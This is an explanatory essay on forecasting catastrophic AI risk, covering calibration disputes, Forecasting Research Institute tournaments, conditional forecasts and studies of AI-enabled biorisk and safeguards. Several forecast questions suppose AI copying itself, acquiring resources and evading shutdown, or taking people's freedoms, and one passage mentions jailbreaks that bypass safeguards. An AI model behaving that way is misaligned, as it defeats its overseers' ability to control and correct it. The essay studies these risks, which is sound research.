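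Records of that size exist. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reported in October 2026 on an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts, which found that forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Researchers can therefore detect when forecasters exaggerate small risks in general. Narayanan and Kapoor are still right about extinction, because nobody has even 83 comparable questions on it, and a forecaster who is well calibrated on elections may not be on AI.

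They suspect that the existing estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Participants in future tournaments with reciprocal scoring can also start from the published medians, so their agreement may mean little.

Another of their arguments is less convincing. They think the logarithmic score's infinite penalty for a mistaken zero will lead an unsure forecaster to report the high end of her range. But a forecaster who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should report the average, about 0.5%. That looks high next to one in a million, but it is also the right number for estimating expected deaths.

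### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that stating probabilities makes people accountable, because others can see who has been right about AI progress. Hickman, who worked at Metaculus and co-wrote the tournament paper, thought that numbers should accompany scenarios and other kinds of analysis. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They support forecasting AI milestones and think a good record on milestones is evidence of skill on later ones. Whether that skill extends to forecasting extinction is still disputed, and the tournament's near-zero correlations support Narayanan and Kapoor on this point.

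The same results also count against their claim that anyone using the tournament's estimates should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. They based this on earlier research in which specialists had done worse. A year later, the two groups proved equally accurate overall, and the superforecasters had been further off about AI.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor objected that uncertainty about the risk also weakens their own case. They say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, which is itself a confident judgement about an unprecedented danger. They recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but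 it doesn't show that the risk is small, and the people who would die in a catastrophe haven't consented to that risk.

A rough probability can also be good enough for some decisions. For example, the table gives the cost per expected life saved for a policy that would cut the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth, in a world of eight billion people.

| Chance of extinction without the policy | If the policy costs $1 billion | If it costs $10 trillion |
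|---|---|---|
| 3% | $42 | $420,000 |
| 0.38% | $330 | $3.3 million |
| 1 in a million | $1.25 million | $12.5 billion |

The cheap policy looks well worth its cost at either of the tournament's medians, and a rich country might pay for it even if the probability were one in a million. The expensive policy might involve halting AI development for years, and whether it is worthwhile depends heavily on the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning is strongest for expensive policies like this. They also warn against treating extinction as infinitely bad, since any probability above zero would then justify any sacrifice.

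The table assumes that somebody knows how much the policy would help. Another reader pointed out that a probability of doom alone does not include this information. For asteroids, one can compare the risk if nobody tries to deflect them with the risk if somebody does. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of building a useful product.

People may also draw different conclusions from the same number. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her probability of doom was only 15%, and they think an optimist's figure should be about a thousand times lower. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert opinion may be the best evidence available but argues that analysts can express uncertainty in ways other than a probability.

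In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and journalist Tim Harford (2026) doubts that even an accurate number would be enough. He retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but did not think seriously about whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a regulator who knew that the chance of an AI catastrophe was exactly 3% would still not know which systems to regulate.

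### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

Very small estimates have a problem of their own. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that when scientists calculate the probability of a disaster, the result holds only if their argument is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, the probability that matters is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

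Suppose a careful report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious mistake, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it does. The chance that the report is seriously mistaken and the disaster happens is then one in a million, a thousand times larger than the report's own figure. If the disaster did happen, it would be much more likely that the report was mistaken than that a one-in-a-billion event had occurred.

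One in a thousand may be too low an estimate of the chance of a serious mistake. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospitals give the wrong dose in about 1–2% of cases, even though a patient's life may depend on it.

Their main examples come from particle physics. Before an American collider opened, some people feared that it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists put the chance below 2 in a billion per year of operation, but their argument had about thirty steps. If each step had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. The safety case did have a flaw. It overlooked the survivorship problem, and nobody noticed until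 the collider had been running for five years. A corrected analysis put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion a year.

The same issue arose with CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which critics feared might create a black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a Future of Humanity Institute conference. Even a one-in-a-million chance of a mistake, combined with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster given that mistake, would produce a risk of 10⁻¹², which is 10²⁸ times larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

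Mangano and a colleague had protected their published analysis against such mistakes by arguing that any black hole would evaporate, that a stable one would probably be unable to lose its electric charge, and that a stable, neutral one would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. A disaster would require all these arguments to fail. Ord and colleagues praised this design but thought the remaining doubt mattered with 6.5 billion lives at stake. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths, and the chance of a flaw was 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought assuming this without a further argument would be too bold.

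That last probability, P(*X* | not *A*), is the weakest part of their case, as they acknowledge. A mistake in a proof that a bridge is safe doesn't change how strong the bridge is, so the probability should be whatever a sensible person would have believed without the proof. Few people would know what to believe about a strange new experiment. Critics worried that the argument could be used to forbid anything, even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues replied that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also applied their reasoning to their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should trust the report's one in a billion, the remaining 10% chance raises the estimate to about one in ten million.

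Their formula raises the tournament's forecasts for 2030 proportionally much more than those for 2100. A superforecaster who gave a one in a million chance of extinction from AI by 2030, and then allowed a 1% chance that the specialists' one in 5,000 was right, should triple her estimate to about three in a million. For 2100, the same 1% chance would raise a forecast of 0.38% only to 0.41%. Careful forecasters may have already included such doubts, and adding them again would then count them twice.

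Doubt about the reasoning can also lower an estimate. A specialist might give 3% because of one argument, but 0.1% without it. If that argument has an even chance of being unsound, the estimate should be about 1.6%. So estimates of AI risk could be too high, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect, even if one-in-a-billion estimates are usually too low, as Ord and his co-authors claim.

### Learning from smaller disasters

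Ord and colleagues recommended checking a risk estimate against smaller, more common disasters when it also implies predictions about them. The Forecasting Research Institute now collects forecasts that would allow this. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook, launched in September 2026, gathers forecasts from four leading AI models about harms ranging from incidents that may occur within a few years to the death of a tenth of humanity. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares the models' forecasts of the worst outcome with those of its expert panel, which answered a similar question in May and June.

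| An AI catastrophe kills at least 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Expert panel | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The models' forecasts also differed from each other, ranging from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050. For 2100, their median was close to the 12% that AI specialists gave in the 2022 tournament. This similarity is not independent support, since the models were probably trained on text that discusses those estimates.

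Harford thinks smaller losses might well be informative about larger risks, and questions about them would at least provide some of the many resolved forecasts needed to assess small probabilities. If forecasters expected ten serious AI incidents by 2030 and there were none, they would have reason to reconsider their estimates of larger risks too.

The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, is more doubtful. Analysts can study the sizes of past terrorist attacks and extend the pattern to larger ones, but AI has killed too few people to show a reliable trend. A trend based on those deaths would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, but only from past AI, while the specialists' 3% is mostly about systems that nobody has built yet.

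## Conditional forecasts about AI and engineered epidemics

AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%, but officials can't tell from these figures what to do. It would help them more to know which events would change either group's mind and which safeguards would lower the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute has therefore made more use of conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens, since the 2022 tournament, in which neither side persuaded the other.

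### A smaller and longer debate

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe a debate the institute ran in April and May 2023. The institute recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the project, recommended many of them.

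Tournament participants had argued in comment threads. In this project, each person also had a video call with an opponent every two weeks. Each had to summarise the other's view before the two looked for questions that might settle their dispute. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

The forecasters predicted whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

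| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |

Little of the small convergence came from the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after GPT-4's release. Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap either, since each side could list the other's best arguments roughly as the other side did. The last row of the table shows that the two sides disagree about more than whether a few people in remote places would survive.

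The groups' forecasts were much closer for a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median worried participant 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about timing, although a sceptic could give a 30% chance because they expect widespread misery and still think extinction unlikely.

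### What a question is worth

The participants' main task was to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and tell them something about 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%. Her estimate if it doesn't must then be

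(0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65 = 15.7%

because the two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, have to average 20%. If Alice expected the news to raise her estimate on average, she should raise it now. One sceptic discovered this during the project, after remarking that there was perhaps a 50% chance that the next seven years would change the forecast, almost certainly upwards. The sceptic concluded that the forecast was too low and multiplied it by ten.

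The value of the question is the improvement Alice can expect in her logarithmic score from learning the answer. If the news moves her from *P* to *Q*, the expected improvement is

*Q* ln(*Q*/*P*) + (1 − *Q*) ln[(1 − *Q*)/(1 − *P*)]

This comes to 0.01835 for a move from 20% to 28% and 0.00615 for a move from 20% to 15.7%. Weighting them by their chances gives

0.35 × 0.01835 + 0.65 × 0.00615 = 0.0104

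The answer to the best possible question would make Alice certain whether the catastrophe will happen. That question would be worth 0.2 × ln(1/0.2) + 0.8 × ln(1/0.8), or 0.500, so the question about AI copying itself is worth about 2% of the maximum, which is typical of the better questions the worried group found. When the researchers picked the most valuable question for each person separately, the median value was 5% of the maximum for the worried group and 10% for the sceptics.

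A question about an alarming event can be worth little by this measure if the event is very unlikely. The sceptics said they would raise their estimates from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030, but they put the chance of this at only about 0.2%. For someone with those beliefs, the question is worth less than 1% of the maximum. To be consistent, a person whose estimate is 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, which limits how much any sceptic can expect to learn.

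### What would change each side's mind

The table gives the median answers to six of the questions. (Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.)

| Event by 2030 | Worried: chance of the event | Worried: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of the event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
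| The median superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| AI solves one of several famous open problems in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

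For each group, the most valuable question was whether people like themselves would change their minds, probably because respondents took such a change as a sign of new evidence. But the sceptics would not have changed their forecasts at all if the alignment researchers had become less worried, which suggests the sceptics put little trust in those researchers' reasoning.

The mathematics question shows why progress in AI may not settle the argument. Both groups thought a solution by 2030 was unlikely, but a solution would not move either group's median estimate of the risk far. Several other popular topics, such as fast American economic growth and compulsory testing of AI systems, had no value for the median person in either group.

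The METR question did most to bring the sides together. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a sceptic they call Blake, who put the risk at 0.2%, and a worried participant they call Yael, who put it at 22.9%. If METR found the dangerous abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, so their gap would grow from 22.7 to 30.3 points. If METR did not find them by the end of 2030, Yael would drop to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to 19.2 points. Combining their forecasts gives a 22% chance of the finding, so the expected gap is

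0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

The best question the project found would therefore narrow the nearly 23-point gap by about one point, mostly because the worried side would become less concerned if nothing happened.

Resolving the question about alignment researchers would, on average, widen the disagreement. Riley, a worried participant, put the risk at 30% and expected to move to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates, or 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, put the risk at practically zero either way. Riley thought there was a 20% chance that the researchers would halve their estimates and Claire thought there was a 1% chance, which combine to about 5%. At that probability, the expected gap between Riley and Claire grows from 30 percentage points to about 33.

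### Conditional trees

The institute also looked for informative questions by interviewing people one at a time. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked each of 21 experts and three superforecasters to name events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change their own estimate of the chance of extinction from AI. Interviewees arranged these events in trees, and the researchers turned them into 75 questions with precise rules.

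Eight superforecasters then compared 13 of these questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 were more valuable than all ten popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as valuable (p = 0.025).

The best question with a 2030 deadline scored 3.55% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question. The 2030 question asks whether AI systems will take basic freedoms from many people in some country, for example by freezing the assets of 1% of the population for over a year or keeping 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election.

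The comparison is a little unfair to the forecasting sites, whose users pick questions because they care about the answers, not because the answers bear on extinction. It does show that people can produce more informative questions when asked, but nobody can begin to check until 2030 whether the answers will change minds as predicted. The method also took a lot of work, because it required turning more than twenty long interviews into questions.

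*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* describes another use for the trees. A reader can put her own probabilities into another person's tree to see what that person's way of dividing up the problem implies for her.

### AI and engineered epidemics

Conditional forecasts are most useful to a government when they concern something it can control. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They asked them to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people, and how that chance would change if AI had various abilities or if governments and companies adopted safeguards.

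| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards in place | 0.4% |

Under one safeguard, companies would keep the inner workings of their most advanced models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's restrictions. Under the other, major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. Together, the safeguards removed about nine tenths of the added risk in the influenza scenario. The 1.5% and 0.4% risk figures belong to different scenarios, so the difference between them does not measure the safeguards' effect.

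Most experts expected AI to gain these abilities between 2030 and 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched a top team on the virology test by April 2025. AI had probably also reached a second milestone, strong performance on long written questions about creating biological threats.

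The first result should have considerably surprised the experts. The question assumed that AI would pass the test by early 2026. An expert who put the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passed can't have given AI more than a 20% chance of passing, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that they should have raised their risk estimates fivefold when they heard the result.

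### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal claim

A conditional forecast is the probability someone would assign to an outcome after learning that another event had happened. The event need not cause the outcome. An AI's high score on a virology test can't start an epidemic, but it may be a sign that AI could help someone who wants to start one.

A conditional forecast can make a policy that reduces risk appear to increase it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI turns out to be alarming, in which case the risk of catastrophe is 30%, and a 70% chance that it turns out to be tame, in which case the risk is 5%. A safety law would cut the risk by a fifth in both cases, but legislators are much more likely to pass it if AI is alarming.

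| | AI is alarming | AI is tame | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 20% | |
| Risk with the law | 24% | 4% | 16.6% |
| Risk without the law | 30% | 5% | 7.4% |

A forecaster who understood all this would correctly say that the risk is more than twice as high if the law passes. An official who mistook her answer for an estimate of the law's effect would reject a policy that reduces the danger.

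Rosenberg and colleagues thought most people in the AI debate treated each event as evidence about the world, so they declined to say whether participants thought any of the events would be good or bad in itself. The biological study reduced this problem by specifying what AI could do before asking about safeguards. Some of the problem may remain, since a government might make DNA checks compulsory only after an attempted attack.

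In their Covid-19 experiment, Karger and colleagues told participants to assume that only the policy changes. This instruction makes the question causal, but nobody can check the answer.

Ordinary conditional forecasts often can't be checked either. If AI never causes two escalating disasters, nobody will find out whether 1.3% was the right estimate of the risk after them. This also weakens the reason to answer carefully. If an event has a chance *c* of happening, a forecaster who reports *r* instead of her true belief *q* expects her Brier score to suffer by only

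*c* (*r* − *q*)²

With *c* at 0.2%, an answer that is ten percentage points away from her belief costs her 0.00002.

A forecaster who dislikes a policy could also exaggerate its dangers, and if officials believed her and rejected the policy, her forecast would never be scored.

### A trial with novices

A randomised trial avoids both problems because chance alone decides who gets the treatment. In mid-2025 Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI's abilities in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. All could use the internet, and some could also use AI models, including models without their usual biological safeguards.

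In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast the results before they were known. The table gives the share of novices who completed all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
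| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages correspond to about five people in one group and four in the other. The success rate with AI was far below the 27% that forecasters expected, but so few people succeeded that AI could still double a novice's chances. The superforecasters' predictions were the closest and the virologists' were the furthest off, although the differences between the panels were not statistically significant.

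Forecasters had underestimated how soon AI would do well on a virology test and overestimated how much it would help a beginner in the lab. The test was apparently a poor guide to the help novices need. Newer models may help more, but after seeing the results, the median forecaster expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

The panel also forecast the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. After hearing the results, 26 people lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. It would rise to 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

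The institute surveyed this panel months after o3 had matched the virologists, which the earlier experts had forecast would raise the risk to 1.5%. Yet the panel's starting median was 0.3%, the same as the earlier experts' baseline, for a slightly broader kind of disaster. The panels contained different people, so this does not prove that anyone was inconsistent. But people may think the world is more dangerous when asked to suppose that AI has passed a test than they do once it has passed. If so, conditional forecasts exaggerate how much a milestone will change people's minds, and a safeguard that looks valuable in the hypothetical world may get less support when the milestone arrives.

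### Has any of this changed a decision?

Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum have argued that forecasting gets more money than its results justify. Josh Rosenberg, the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive and the lead researcher on the AI debate, replied that the institute's work had informed AI companies' rules for handling more capable models and had reached senior American national security officials. He could not give most of the details because they were confidential.

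One critic answered that supporters must show that a forecast improved a policy, not just say that it informed one. Another complaint was that Rosenberg's defence depended mostly on AI. Rosenberg agreed with the first point and said the institute had shown its evidence to its funders. He accepted that the institute should compete with other AI projects for money, but thought it should be compared with organisations that publish data for everyone, such as Epoch AI, whose benefits are also hard to trace.

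The clearest public example of a decision plausibly linked to the forecasts comes from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Participants in the 2022 tournament expected AI to master most existing tests within a few years, and their forecasts on those tests did little to explain their disagreement about AI's dangers. Rosenberg says these results helped persuade Open Philanthropy to invite proposals for better tests. However, Open Philanthropy had also funded the AI debate and the conditional trees, so it was unusually receptive.

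Karger takes a middle position. He told Rodriguez and Harris that weather forecasts have clearly saved lives, but that there is less evidence that probabilities from panels of people are useful. Policymakers find it harder to act on a number from strangers recruited online than on an analyst's account of how something might happen. Rosenberg likewise thinks forecasts work best alongside detailed research, and admits that they have had far less influence than he had hoped. He was also disappointed by how often both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress.

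The critics are right that outsiders can't give credit for confidential successes, but the biological study shows what a useful forecast could look like. In its influenza scenario, the two safeguards lower the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points, or at least 850 fewer expected deaths a year. A government undecided about requiring checks on DNA orders could compare that figure with the cost, though one that already planned to require them would learn little. Rosenberg expects AI to make such forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper, which would weaken the complaint about money but would not show that the forecasts were right or well used.
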